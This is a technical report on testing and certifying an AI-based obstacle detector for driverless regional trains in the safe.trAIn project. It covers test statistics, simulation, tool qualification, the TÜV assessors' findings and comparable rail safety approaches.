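- **Component level.** Testers run one part alone, such as the track detector.
- **Integration level.** They connect several parts, such as the camera and laser detectors and the software that merges their results.
- **System level.** They run the whole chain, from the sensor data to the final list of obstacles.

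A system test can show that the detector missed a worker. Lower-level tests help determine whether the camera network failed to detect the worker or the fusion step discarded a correct detection.

"System" here means the perception software. Zeller's chart of test levels also includes higher levels for the train's control system and the train itself, but these are outside the project's scope. The tests therefore can't show how soon a real train's brakes would respond.

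Apache Airflow, a program that carries out jobs in a set order, manages each run:

1. It loads test data from ai.store, Siemens Mobility's storage system for sensor data and AI models, and prepares them.
2. It takes the AI models from the same store and runs the detector on the data.
3. It calculates the metrics, such as recall.
4. It writes the results back to ai.store and sends them to nLoop, the project's safety case tool.

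In Zeller's diagram, the test field also sets up the computers it needs before a run and removes them afterwards. This makes runs easier to repeat, because nothing left over from one test can affect the next.

Unlike a real test run, a recording also can't show how the train would respond to the detector. If the detector triggers braking at 500 m, the train in the recording still carries on at its original speed. Testers can see when the detector first detected the obstacle, but they have to calculate whether the train would have stopped before reaching it.

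### From a description to a test scenario

The partners took over scenario-based testing from the car industry. Testers start with a situation in words and make it more exact in two steps, as in this invented example:

| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | A description that uses terms from the ODD | A train approaches a person standing on the track in the rain |
| Logical scenario | A range for each parameter | Speed 40–115 km/h, rain 0–10 mm per hour, first view at 200–600 m, height of the person 1.0–2.0 m |
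| Concrete scenario | One value for each parameter | 80 km/h, 4 mm per hour, 450 m, 1.7 m |

Only the concrete scenario is exact enough to run. With five values for each of the four parameters, the logical scenario gives 5⁴ = 625 concrete ones, and two more parameters would raise this to 15,625. Testers therefore have to choose which ones to run, based on their purpose.

Testers should pick many difficult scenarios to find weaknesses, but to estimate the miss rate in service they need scenarios in the proportions a train would meet them. Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of obstacles in heavy rain and 0.5 per cent in other weather. If half the test scenarios have heavy rain, the measured miss rate is 5.25 per cent. If heavy rain accounts for only 5 per cent of real encounters, the true rate is 0.98 per cent, and the detector just meets its target. Testers can correct for this by weighting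 the results, but they need to know how common each condition is among real encounters, which are too rare for good statistics. Zeller's proposal to measure recall by scenario doesn't specify the weights.

### Where the test data came from

The real recordings come from the site of Havelländische Eisenbahn in Berlin-Spandau, where Siemens Mobility already had a test vehicle with sensors. The vehicle drove towards selected obstacles, including dummies of people and cars. Siemens Mobility, Siemens AG and SETLabs Research labelled the recordings. Testers need these labels to recognise when the detector misses an obstacle. Zeller explains that the project later compares the detector's output with the labels to determine the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

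BIT Technology Solutions produced synthetic scenes using technical information from Siemens Mobility. The German rail industry's interest in simulation extends well beyond this project. Digitale Schiene Deutschland explains in *digital twin* that a simulator can stage a rare incident, such as a suitcase on the track, as often as needed without occupying a real line. Digitale Schiene Deutschland expects to simulate far more training data than it records, because the German network is about 33,000 km long and a detector must work there in every season and kind of weather.

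In *safe.trAIn Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Otto von Guericke University Magdeburg describes its work on scenarios for situations that rarely occur on ordinary journeys, including unusual objects on the line, encounters with other road users, and missing sensor data. The university also wrote software that reads the machine-readable ODD and links it to the metrics, so testers can check which conditions their scenarios cover.

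OSDaR23, one of the public data sets used for training, consists of 45 short sequences recorded on railway lines in Hamburg with cameras, laser scanners, radar and other sensors. It is useful for training detectors on simultaneous data from several sensors, but it could not replace the staged encounters, because 45 sequences of ordinary traffic contain few dangerous obstacles, if any. Developers also can't use a sequence as an independent test of a detector they trained on it.

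### The results that are public

Meller and colleagues describe separate reports on AI components and an overall validation report that uses precision and recall to evaluate the complete system. They publish no values from the overall report. Röhrig writes that detection performance in first tests was insufficient for the intended use, but he gives no figures either. No measured precision, recall or detection range for the complete system appears to be public.

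The nearest published figure is the 17 per cent recall from Fraunhofer's inspection of one person detector on single images. TÜV NORD Systems didn't report how far short of 600 m the prototype's range fell.

Meller and colleagues also write that the project successfully validated its technical concepts in realistic test scenarios. This is compatible with Röhrig's finding if "concepts" means the methods, such as the test field and the metrics, rather than the detector's performance. Röhrig's verdict on performance is more specific, and nothing in the public reports contradicts it.

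Even a published precision would be hard to interpret, because it depends on how often obstacles appear in the test. For example, a detector might find 99 per cent of obstacles and give one false alarm per 1,000 km. In a test with 100 obstacles on 100 km of track, it would make about 99 correct detections and 0.1 false ones, a precision of 99.9 per cent. On a train that covers 100,000 km and meets one obstacle in a year, it would give about 100 false alarms for each correct one, a precision of about 1 per cent. The number of false alarms per kilometre would be more useful to an operator.

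### How many encounters a 1 per cent miss rate demands

If a detector misses each obstacle with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it misses none in *n* encounters is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. To support a miss rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the test must be long enough that a detector with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would pass it at most 5 per cent of the time:

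*0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1*

The testers therefore need 299 encounters without a miss. If they want to allow one miss, they have to add the probability of exactly one:

*0.99ⁿ + n · 0.01 · 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05*

The smallest number that satisfies this is 473. The table continues the calculation and shows how often a detector better than required would pass.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 0.1% |
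|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 77% | over 99% |

A detector that misses half as many obstacles as the target allows would fail the shortest test almost four times out of five. A manufacturer therefore needs either a detector with a miss rate far below 1 per cent or a much longer test. The testers must also set the permitted number of misses in advance. If they plan 299 encounters, see one miss and then extend the test to 473, an inadequate detector gets a second chance to pass, and the confidence drops below 95 per cent.

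Setting aside 0.2 percentage points for unnoticed equipment failures raises the shortest test from 299 to 373 encounters without a miss.

These numbers are small by the standards of software testing, and a test site could stage 299 approaches to a dummy in a few weeks. It is harder to meet the calculation's assumption that the encounters are independent and represent conditions on the real line.

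### Why video frames and repeated runs count for less

A camera that takes ten images a second records 300 images during a 30-second approach. Twenty approaches give 6,000 images, which looks like far more than 299 tests. But successive images of one person are not independent, because the network tends to miss the person in all of them for the same reason. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent observations with

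*n_eff = k · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)*

where *k* is the number of approaches, *m* the number of images in each and *ρ* the correlation between images of the same approach. With a correlation of 0.9, the 6,000 images are worth about 22 independent ones.

Repeated runs have the same problem in a weaker form. Suppose testers use five dummies for 299 approaches, and clothing or build prevents the detector from recognising 5 per cent of the people who might stand on a track. If the dummies represent a random sample of everyone who might stand there, the chance that the detector can recognise all five is 0.95⁵ = 77 per cent. The test would then probably end without a miss, although the true miss rate is five times the limit. The testers would have learned little about people who differ from the five dummies. This is a practical concern, since the Berlin recordings that Fraunhofer had included only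 two real people.

Röhrig found neither the representativeness nor the statistical significance of the project's tests convincing. He suggests limited resources and data as a possible reason. More runs on the same site would mainly improve the statistical significance.

### Why each condition needs its own count

A test of 299 encounters can support a claim about the average miss rate over all conditions. If 5 per cent of the encounters were at night, there were only about 15 of them. Fifteen encounters without a miss support only a claim that the miss rate at night is below 18 per cent, since 0.82¹⁵ is about 0.05. A manufacturer needs 299 night encounters without a miss to claim a rate below 1 per cent at night.

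The same applies to every other condition with its own claim, so day, night, rain and snow would take 4 × 299 = 1,196 encounters. Separate claims for people and large obstacles would double this to 2,392, even without combinations such as snow at night. The manufacturer can run fewer tests by claiming only an average, but then the safety case gives no assurance that the system will detect a track worker at night. It can also exclude snow from the ODD, which removes 299 encounters per type of obstacle, but then the train cannot run in snow.

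### When a simulated encounter counts

Simulation could supply the missing encounters cheaply, provided the detector misses obstacles in simulated scenes about as often as in comparable real ones. Suppose the detector misses nothing in 290 simulated and 9 real encounters. If the simulated scenes are realistic, the test supports the 1 per cent target. If they are easier than real ones, only the nine real encounters count, and they support no stronger claim than a miss rate below 28 per cent.

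Testers can check the simulator against reality by rebuilding real test runs in it and comparing the results run by run. A good detector will miss hardly any obstacles in either the recordings or the simulation, so it helps to compare the distance at which it first detects the obstacle. If it detects a dummy at 420 m in the recording but at 550 m in the simulation, the simulation is too easy.

When the real runs use dummies, this comparison can show that a simulated dummy resembles a real one, but not that either resembles a person. Simulated scenes, like repeated runs, can also depend on each other. A thousand scenes made from twenty computer models of people differ in weather and distance but show only twenty different people.

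Simulation is more dependable for finding weaknesses than as statistical evidence, because the project couldn't demonstrate that its synthetic scenes matched reality. When the detector misses an obstacle in simulation, developers can still check for the same failure on a real track.

### Joining three lifecycles

All of this testing applies to one version of the detector, and developers expect to change it often. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, give three reasons. The train may reveal an unexpected weakness in service, its surroundings may change, or new rules may require additional tests. "MLOps" is the software industry's term for combining the development of learned models with their operation, so that experience in use leads quickly to new versions. The usual form has no place for a safety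 case, so the project added one and joined three lifecycles:

| Lifecycle | Stages |
|---|---|
| System engineering | Domain analysis, system specification, detailed architecture, conventional software, integration of software and models, virtual test field, integration with hardware, field test, operation |
| Data and model | Data preparation, model design, training, verification |
| Safety | Hazard and risk analysis, failure and deficiency analysis, safety concept, safety case, independent assessment, monitoring and data collection |

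The nine system engineering stages cover the phases of EN 50126 except manufacture and decommissioning, which machine learning doesn't change.

An example shows how the lifecycles connect. Suppose monitoring suggests that the detector has difficulty with people under umbrellas. Engineers check whether the ODD and the hazard analysis cover such people. The ODD, the architecture and the safety requirements then determine which images the data team must collect. Developers retrain the network, verify it on its own and integrate it with the other software. The detector then undergoes tests in the virtual test field and on the train's hardware, and each stage provides evidence for the safety case. After an independent assessment, the new version enters service.

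The failure and deficiency analysis covers broken parts as well as parts that work as designed but not well enough. For example, "the train fails to detect a person" could have one branch for a broken camera and another for a network that doesn't recognise a person under an umbrella. A conventional fault analysis might include only the broken camera.

Field tests start in shadow mode and continue in operative mode, in which the new software can also apply the brakes. Shadow mode is safe, but it provides few encounters with real obstacles. If a train meets a dangerous obstacle once in two years, 100 trains would need about six years to collect 299 encounters. Someone would also have to find the obstacles that both the software and the driver missed. Shadow mode is therefore much better for measuring false alarms than misses.

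### How the pipeline renews the evidence

The project automated part of this process with a pipeline. GitLab, a platform for managing program code, starts the pipeline when a developer changes something. The pipeline fetches the data, trains the network, evaluates and verifies it, and packages it for the virtual test field. The results go to ai.store, and nLoop links them to the claims in the safety case. If the required track detection score is at least 0.90 and the new network reaches only 0.89, the new report can show that the results no longer support the claim.

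The Magdeburg team stored its results with the versions of the model and data set. Without this, nobody could tell whether a score rose from 0.89 to 0.91 because the network improved or because someone removed difficult images from the test.

Zeller's diagram also shows the pipeline storing images with bad predictions and loading them again, which is an efficient way to find useful training material. But if the images come from the test set, they stop being independent evidence once the network has trained on them, and the testers have to replace them with new encounters.

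The technology company bridgefield built a separate platform, SafAIre, for evaluating individual models. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)* (Engel and Ortmeier, 2025) describes how users upload a model, test it on standard data and under simulated faults, and receive a digitally signed report. Engel and Ortmeier tried the platform with YOLO v7, a widely used general object detector, and conclude that the platform assesses safety performance reliably, though their summary contains no scores. The signature lets an assessor detect later changes to the report, but a signed report based on unsuitable test data is still weak evidence.

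### What still needs a person

| Task | What software can do | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Check, assemble and publish data sets | Decide what to record and inspect labels |
| Network | Train, evaluate and package it | Choose its design |
| Tests | Run stored scenarios and calculate metrics | Choose the scenarios and interpret the results |
| Safety analysis | Keep the analysis linked to the system model | Identify causes and countermeasures |
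| Safety case | Insert new results and compare them with thresholds | Set the thresholds and revise the argument |
| Assessment | Supply the documents | Judge whether the evidence is sufficient |

Zeller and colleagues say that defining the architecture can't be automated and that a safety analysis is hardly possible without experts. In 2023 they also listed as an open question how software could adapt the safety case when the operational design domain (ODD) or the data change.

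Meller and colleagues sound more confident at the end of the project. They write that the pipeline automatically updates the affected safety case when a model or parameter changes, and that the project showed how to keep the related safety analyses and test results consistent. But the project generated automatic validation reports for only two components. "Updates the evidence" would be more accurate than "updates the safety case", because software can replace a score of 0.91 with 0.93, but a person has to rewrite the argument if developers replace an explainable network with a deep one and the argument depended on the explanation.

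Automation is still valuable because people make mistakes when they copy hundreds of results by hand, and an outdated score in a safety case can mislead an assessor. It also makes frequent retraining practical for the developer, and the independent assessment then becomes the slowest step.

### Approving a retrained model already in service

Railways traditionally update safety-related software at intervals of months or years because reassessment takes long. Zeller and colleagues want to adapt models frequently and reassess the system quickly. They leave open how developers can deliver the necessary documents after every short development cycle, and how an assessor can reuse earlier results for a changed system.

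Earlier test results are difficult to reuse because retraining a network to fix one weakness can create another. In conventional software, an engineer can often show that a correction to the door control doesn't affect the speed control, so the old speed control tests remain valid. After retraining a network, developers have to repeat all its tests.

Recorded encounters make retesting faster, since a computer can replay all of them overnight. The total number of misses isn't enough to judge the result. If the old and new versions each miss two of 1,000 obstacles, but different ones, the miss rate is unchanged even though the new version misses two obstacles that the train in service would have detected. An assessor should therefore see which obstacles had a different result, and the developers should explain why the new misses are acceptable.

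If the developers learn which encounters the network missed, they can train it on similar scenes, and the next replay will overstate its performance. The assessor could keep a secret set of encounters and tell the developers only whether the network passed. This would prevent such training from inflating the result, but it would also withhold the information most useful for repairing a dangerous weakness. A workable compromise would be to reveal the misses and replace those encounters with new ones, although this creates a continuing need for new test data.

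Under the EU's Common Safety Method, a company that makes a safety-related change has to judge whether it is significant, and significant changes need an independent assessment of the risk management. The criteria are the possible consequences of a failure, the change's novelty and complexity, how easily the company can monitor and reverse it, and its combined effect with earlier changes. Retraining a detector is easy to reverse, because the operator can reload the old weights, but a failure can kill people, and the operator can hardly monitor which obstacles the detector misses. Many small retrainings may also add up to a very different detector, even if each seemed insignificant.

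An assessor could approve the retraining process in advance, with fixed limits on what may change and fixed tests for each new version. The safe MLOps process provides much of the record-keeping this would need, but it doesn't specify which changes would fall within the limits, and safe.trAIn never took a retrained model through approval for service.

An operator who discovers a dangerous weakness can't wait for these questions to be settled, and has to restrict the ODD until an approved version is ready.

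## What the three TÜV assessors concluded

Three TÜV companies took part in assessing safe.trAIn's safety case. Two of them, TÜV NORD and TÜV Rheinland, have published their conclusions, and both consider the method promising but the evidence insufficient. No final report by the third company, TÜV SÜD, appears to be public.

### A trial assessment of a concept

Röhrig describes a three-stage plan in which the assessors would help define the requirements, check during development whether the partners met them, and judge the finished safety case. Missing test data delayed the last stage, which left little time for the usual exchange in which an assessor raises objections and the developers answer with new evidence.

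The safety case drew on the architecture description, the validation reports, the list of AI safety concerns and the fact sheets on the metrics. Meller and colleagues report that the partners introduced a release process for such documents only in the second-to-last round of the project. Assessors depend on this kind of process because a test report on one version of a network is weak evidence about the next version.

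TÜV NORD Systems says the safety case it assessed was essentially limited to the problems of machine learning. A complete one would also have to cover matters such as hardware failures, electromagnetic interference and maintenance. Because the detector was only a prototype, the assessors looked at how the partners had shown that its AI functions were suitable, or would have to show this in future. A sound plan could therefore count in the project's favour even if nobody had carried it out.

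| | Trial assessment in safe.trAIn | Assessment for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A prototype and the concept for its safety case | The final system, for a stated use |
| Scope | Mainly the AI aspects | All hazards the system can cause or fail to prevent |
| Evidence | Existing results and plans for later proof | Completed proof |
| Question | Could an argument of this kind work? | Is this system safe enough? |
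| Result of a serious gap | Advice for later projects | The developer closes the gap or restricts the use |

### The findings

| Subject | TÜV NORD | TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The system does not reach the required 600 m | Performance in first tests is insufficient for the intended use |
| Effectiveness of safety measures | The proof has to be more complete and thorough | The partners did not fully provide the proof |
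| Acceptance criteria and thresholds | – | The choice is not yet convincing |
| Saliency maps | – | Their interpretation is highly subjective |
| Tests | – | Representativeness and statistical significance are not yet convincing |
| Explainability | – | Weak for the individual AI components |
| Safety case as a whole | Less mature than for conventional software | Unconvincing in many respects |
| Development tools | The project did not examine their suitability | The project did not examine their qualification |
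| Method | Suitable in principle | Promising |

A dash means that TÜV NORD's summary of its results doesn't mention the subject.

An operator can make up for one of the two detection findings, the short range, by running the train more slowly. With a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 0.9 m/s², a detector that reached only 400 m would still let a train stop from about 93 km/h. Lower speed helps much less if the detector overlooks people at every distance. In the summary sheet to his report, Röhrig writes that the test performance rules out the intended use, which suggests that a speed limit alone would not solve the problem.

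Both companies criticise the proof that safety measures work, and Röhrig calls such proof extremely laborious. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose the detectors miss 3 per cent of obstacles, and a monitor has to catch two thirds of those misses to bring the rate down to 1 per cent. Testers can try the monitor only on obstacles that the detectors missed. To support the claim with 95 per cent confidence, they need eight such misses and the monitor has to catch them all, because a monitor that catches only two thirds would do so with a probability of (2/3)⁸, or about 0.04. Collecting eight misses takes about 270 encounters. Even a monitor that catches 90 per cent would fail this test more than half the time. If the developers then add another measure for the remaining 1 per cent, testers need about 800 encounters to collect eight misses for its test.

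Röhrig suggests that limited resources and data may explain why parts of the argument were unconvincing. He concludes that the partners would "merely" have to apply their basic method more comprehensively and precisely, which is generous given his other findings. More money would pay for more test encounters, but the project had no sufficient method for finding corner cases or for showing that synthetic images match real ones. Röhrig also writes that doubts remain about whether anyone can objectively verify that generally applicable measures for machine learning work.

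The trial also could not show that the method works for a good detector. A safety case for an inadequate detector should fail, so revealing the weaknesses counts in the process's favour. A stronger test would be to produce a safety case that convinces an assessor, which nobody has yet done with this method.

### What a class T3 tool is

Both assessors noticed that the project had not examined the software used to build and test the networks. EN 50128 and EN 50716 sort such tools into three classes according to the harm that a fault in them can do:

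- **T1** tools produce nothing that can end up in the safety software. A text editor for writing requirements is an example.
- **T2** tools help to test or verify the software. A fault can hide a mistake but can't create one. A program that measures test coverage belongs here.
- **T3** tools produce output that becomes part of the safety software or its data, directly or indirectly. The standard example is a compiler, which translates a programmer's text into instructions for the processor.

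A faulty compiler can introduce errors into the train's software even if the programmers made none. For tools of this kind, classed as T3, the developer therefore needs evidence that the output matches its specification or that any failures in it would be detected. Providing this evidence is called tool qualification.

Röhrig writes that many machine-learning tools belong in T3 and that users can't fully check whether their results are correct and complete. He doesn't assign classes to the project's individual tools, but the definitions suggest the following:

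| Tool | Likely class |
|---|---|
| Software that trains the networks | T3 |
| Scripts that convert image labels | T3 if a network learns from the labels, T2 if they serve only for tests |
| Simulator for synthetic scenes | T3 for training images, T2 for test images |
| Software that calculates recall | T2 |
| nLoop, which compares results with thresholds | T2 |

Retraining can move an evaluation tool from class T2, where it would normally belong, to T3. The project's pipeline stores images that the network predicted badly. If a network is then trained on those images, the tool that selected them has influenced the network's weights.

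### How a tool fault reaches the train unseen

TÜV NORD Systems explains that tools matter more in machine learning than in conventional development, because training software produces the network's function from example data. It adds that tool faults that cause product faults are harder to find.

Suppose the program that loads the training images skips every file it can't read, and the night recordings are in a format it doesn't support. Training finishes normally and produces a working network, but one trained without any images of people at night. In service, it misses half of the people at night and 0.5 per cent of those by day. If 5 per cent of encounters happen at night, the overall miss rate is about 3 per cent.

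A test should reveal this, but developers often use the same loading program for the test images. The program skips the night images again, and the measured miss rate is 0.5 per cent, so the network appears to meet the 1 per cent target. A reviewer would not notice the fault from the weights, and no error message appears. Validas' *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications*, a page from a company with a commercial interest in the subject, warns of this kind of fault in data preparation, training and evaluation.

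This particular fault is easy to catch once somebody thinks of it, because the developers only have to compare the number of files with the number of images used. A general proof that the tools work is much harder. The railway standards allow several kinds of evidence for T3 tools, and each runs into difficulties with training software:

- **Successful use in the past.** Popular training software has a great many users, but few of them build safety functions. A fault that makes a network slightly worse may never be reported, because users expect networks to make mistakes. Developers also have to justify each new version of a tool, and this software changes often.
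- **Validation of the tool.** Testers can give a tool inputs for which they know the right output. This works for a single calculation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. It doesn't work for a complete training run, because nobody knows what the right weights are.
- **A second, different tool.** Developers can train the network again with other software and compare the results. But two training runs usually give different weights even without a fault, so only the performance is comparable. If two equally good networks each miss 1 per cent of obstacles and their misses are independent, their totals in 1,000 encounters will often differ by four or more. A tool fault that adds 0.4 percentage points to the miss rate could easily go unnoticed, although it would use up two fifths of the allowance.

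A developer could reasonably argue that training software needs no qualification if the finished network passes a good enough test, since a network that really detects 99 per cent of obstacles does so whatever happened during training. The test tools would then have to be reliable and share no faulty programs with the training. The tests would also have to represent the real line, and Röhrig found the project's tests unconvincing on that point.

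The tested network must also be the one on the train. Developers often convert a network before installing it, for example by rounding its weights so that it runs faster on a small computer. The conversion program is also a T3 tool, and tests run before the conversion can't reveal its faults.

The project's failure to examine its tools weakens several parts of the safety case, because every recall figure and every comparison with a threshold depends on software that nobody had shown to be correct. In his summary sheet, Röhrig writes that some tools for testing and assessing the AI were insufficiently qualified, but in his full report he writes only that the project did not investigate their qualification. The full report's wording is safer because it doesn't imply that anybody checked the tools and found them inadequate. Röhrig recommends that tool qualification become a fixed part of future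 safety arguments.

### From checking rules to judging arguments

An assessor of conventional software can answer yes or no to many questions, such as whether the team applied the techniques required at SIL 2. Meller and colleagues point out that no such requirements exist for assessing an AI-based perception system. Both TÜV companies conclude that the assessor has to concentrate on the particular application and its safety argument. Röhrig adds that the result depends heavily on the assessor's expertise.

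The change is one of degree, because conventional assessors also use judgement, for example when a team gives reasons for omitting a highly recommended technique. The conclusion is convincing even though it suits companies that sell expertise, because an assessor can't check conformity with a rule that nobody has written. A later standard with firm requirements for machine learning could reverse part of the shift.

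For now, two competent assessors may disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose a manufacturer presents 473 encounters with a single miss, all recorded at one test site with five dummies. One assessor accepts the result because there are enough encounters for a 1 per cent target. Another rejects it because tests with five dummies provide little evidence about detecting people in general. If manufacturers can predict which assessor will be more lenient, they have a reason to choose that one.

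Under EU law, a lenient judgement can carry over into later assessments. The Common Safety Method bars another assessment body from calling an existing safety assessment report into question when it assesses the same system, provided that the conditions of use are the same and the criteria for acceptable risk are equivalent. This saves manufacturers from proving the same thing repeatedly, which is reasonable when assessors apply the same detailed standards. It is riskier when the first report rests mainly on one expert's opinion of a data set.

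Meller and colleagues report that the TÜV organisations produced an assessment of the concept within the Safe.trAIn project. The close match between the findings of TÜV NORD and TÜV Rheinland is therefore weak evidence that independent assessors would reach the same conclusion. The project could have measured how far assessors agree by having the three companies judge the same safety case separately.

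A shared list of questions might reduce the differences. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025), which was not one of the project's assessors, has presented an audit catalogue for AI in safety-critical applications. It covers secure software development, functional trustworthiness, and ethics and data protection, and is meant to turn requirements into verifiable criteria. Such a catalogue can ensure that every assessor asks where the test data came from, but someone still has to decide whether five dummies are enough for a particular railway.

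The dependence on individual judgement also limits what other developers can reuse from safe.trAIn. A team building a detector for trams could reuse the list of concerns and the structure of the argument, but it would have to derive its own thresholds, because trams run among pedestrians and brake over much shorter distances. An assessor would have to examine the reasons for those thresholds from the beginning.

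### Siemens Mobility's account and the assessors' double role

Meller and colleagues summarise the TÜV companies' assessment more favourably. They write that the companies found the validation approaches and basic procedure plausible and understandable, with a reservation about the prototype stage. This summary matches what the two assessors say about the method but leaves out the insufficient detection performance, the unconvincing thresholds and tests, and the unexamined tools.

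The reservation about the prototype explains some of these omissions, since nobody expects a prototype to perform like a finished product. But readers could take it to mean that only further development is missing. Röhrig goes further, writing that neither the technology nor the proof of its safety has reached the required level, especially for obstacle detection, and that this limits any immediate use of the approach.

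The accounts also differ on what the assessment achieved. Meller and colleagues say it provides a framework for a future assessment under EN 50129 and lays the basis for approving a driverless regional train. Röhrig regards the project as an example of an approach that the partners had not yet fully carried out. The assessment can be called a framework on either account, but calling it a basis for approval is an overstatement, since the assessors found the safety case unconvincing. The assessors' own words deserve more weight, because Siemens Mobility was summarising a verdict on its own work.

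The assessors were also involved in the project. TÜV Rheinland led the work package that set the requirements for the safety case, and TÜV NORD helped to identify the test criteria. Röhrig also mentions his company's work in the packages on architecture and the safety concept. Some involvement was unavoidable because the project had no existing criteria and needed people who knew what an assessor would accept. Early advice can also prevent a developer from spending years on evidence that nobody will recognise.

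Because the assessors were also partners in the project, their criticism is more credible than their praise for the method. A partner has little to gain from reporting that a joint project fell short, but the assessors had helped to shape what they were judging. They may also have found it harder to notice requirements they had left out themselves. Röhrig, for example, criticises the choice of acceptance criteria but doesn't make clear whether he includes the 1 per cent target, which came from the package that TÜV Rheinland led.

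A manufacturer seeking actual approval would need an assessor who had no part in the design. That assessor could start from the TÜV companies' list of gaps, but would have to make a new judgment about whether the method is suitable.

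## How other rail projects argue for the same function

Safe.trAIn kept EN 50129 as the framework for its safety case and added sections on machine learning. Some other projects used a different standard for perception or calculated the risk differently, and several later ones simplified the detector's task.

### A separate standard for perception

Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte (2022), in *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, designed a train controller that keeps the parts needing a new kind of approval to a minimum. Learned components only interpret sensor data and report an obstacle and its distance to the kernel, a central computer that follows fixed rules. If the obstacle is far away, the kernel slows the train with the normal brakes, since the obstacle may be an animal that walks off in time. If the obstacle stays, the kernel stops the train. If the obstacle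 is too close for the normal brakes, the kernel uses the emergency brakes. Engineers can specify and test these rules completely, so the kernel can be approved under EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129 like any other train protection system.

For perception, the three researchers use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that also requires a safety case. Developers identify the hazards that autonomy creates, describe the ODD, and show how each stage, from sensing to braking, contributes to those hazards and what controls them. Most of the standard's examples come from road traffic.

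A developer who follows UL 4600 can depart from the technique tables of EN 50128 without justifying it, but must persuade a railway assessor to accept a non-railway standard. UL 4600 also doesn't specify a miss rate for a particular SIL, so the developer still needs a target and enough test encounters to show that the detector meets it.

Peleska and colleagues call their evaluation a thought experiment. They conclude that an assessor could certify such a controller for freight trains and metros, but not for high-speed passenger trains, because experiments with obstacle detection only cover speeds up to 120 km/h. They don't assess slow regional trains, which would be within that range. They also leave out the module that would detect faults in the train itself, such as unusual noises, because it is unclear how well it would have to perform.

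### A hazard rate for freight trains

A real approval would also need risk figures. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculated these for freight trains at GoA4 in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*. Their target is less than one undetected obstacle in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), which corresponds to SIL 3. They consider this strict enough because a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

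The detector has three modules, each with two camera channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes as soon as the three modules disagree. Equipment faults aside, the train therefore overlooks an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

The assessment has five steps:

1. Draw a fault tree of the ways in which a module can overlook an obstacle.
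2. Estimate how often each channel gives a wrong answer.
3. Test whether the two channels of a module make their mistakes independently.
4. Calculate the module's failure probability with a Markov model, which describes the module as a set of states with a rate for each change between them.
5. Combine the three modules.

In their example, the researchers assume that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles and that the train encounters an obstacle or degraded sensor data twice in 24 hours.

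| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of one module | 0.04 × 0.04 | 0.16% |
| Hazard rate with one module | 2/24 × 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| Joint miss rate of three modules | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazard rate with three modules | 2/24 × 0.0016³ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |

The final figure is almost 300 times better than the target. For a single module, the paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which doesn't follow from its inputs. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because a single module fails the target with either the stated or the correct value.

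Gleirscher and colleagues assumed the 4 per cent figure, guided by published error rates, and did not measure it on a particular detector. The figure is also not tied to a detection distance. A freight train that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs more than 1,100 m to stop from 120 km/h, so a channel could recognise 96 per cent of obstacles, but many of them too late for the train to stop.

The assumed frequency of dangerous obstacles matters just as much. Safe.trAIn expected less than one a year. At one every 5,000 hours, a single module would have a hazard rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is about three times the target rather than more than a thousand times the target.

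To estimate the error rate of the neural network in step 2, the researchers propose a test based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random picture cards somebody has to buy to complete a set. They divide the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes and draw random obstacle images until every class has appeared. The expected number of images is

*E(X) = ∫₀^∞ (1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − e^(−pᵢx))) dx*

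where *pᵢ* is the share of obstacles in class *i*. Ten equally common classes take about 29 images on average. The researchers then suppose that there is another class that the network always misses, and extend the test until it would almost certainly have turned up. If that class made up 1 per cent of obstacles, finding all eleven would take more than 100 images on average.

This is a sensible way to search for systematic gaps, but it needs many obstacle images in realistic proportions, which are scarce. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, developed the mathematics of the classes further in a project led by Airbus. They used freight trains as their example because they did not have enough specifications and data for aircraft.

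### How much depends on independence

The calculation multiplies six miss rates, which is valid only if the channels miss obstacles independently. Suppose one obstacle in 1,000 is of a kind that all six channels miss, such as a person in dark clothes lying between the rails at night. The hazard rate is then at least 2/24 × 0.001, or 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, more than 800 times the target.

To meet the target at the assumed frequency, all six channels must miss the same obstacle in no more than about 1.2 of every million encounters. When one channel misses an obstacle, the other five may all miss it too in only about one case in 33,000. Six channels that all rely on cameras are unlikely to be that independent. Demonstrating the required joint miss rate by direct testing, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 2.5 million independent encounters without a joint miss.

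Gleirscher and colleagues recognise bad weather as a shared cause of channel failures. They expect at least one channel to detect that its images are useless and report a failure, which stops the train. This is plausible in dense fog, when the images contain no shapes. It is less convincing when a low sun hides one person and leaves the rest of the scene sharp.

For the remaining causes, Peleska and colleagues propose a chi-squared test. Software marks the pixels essential to each channel's answer, and the test checks whether the two sets are related. In their example, one channel recognises a vehicle by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille.

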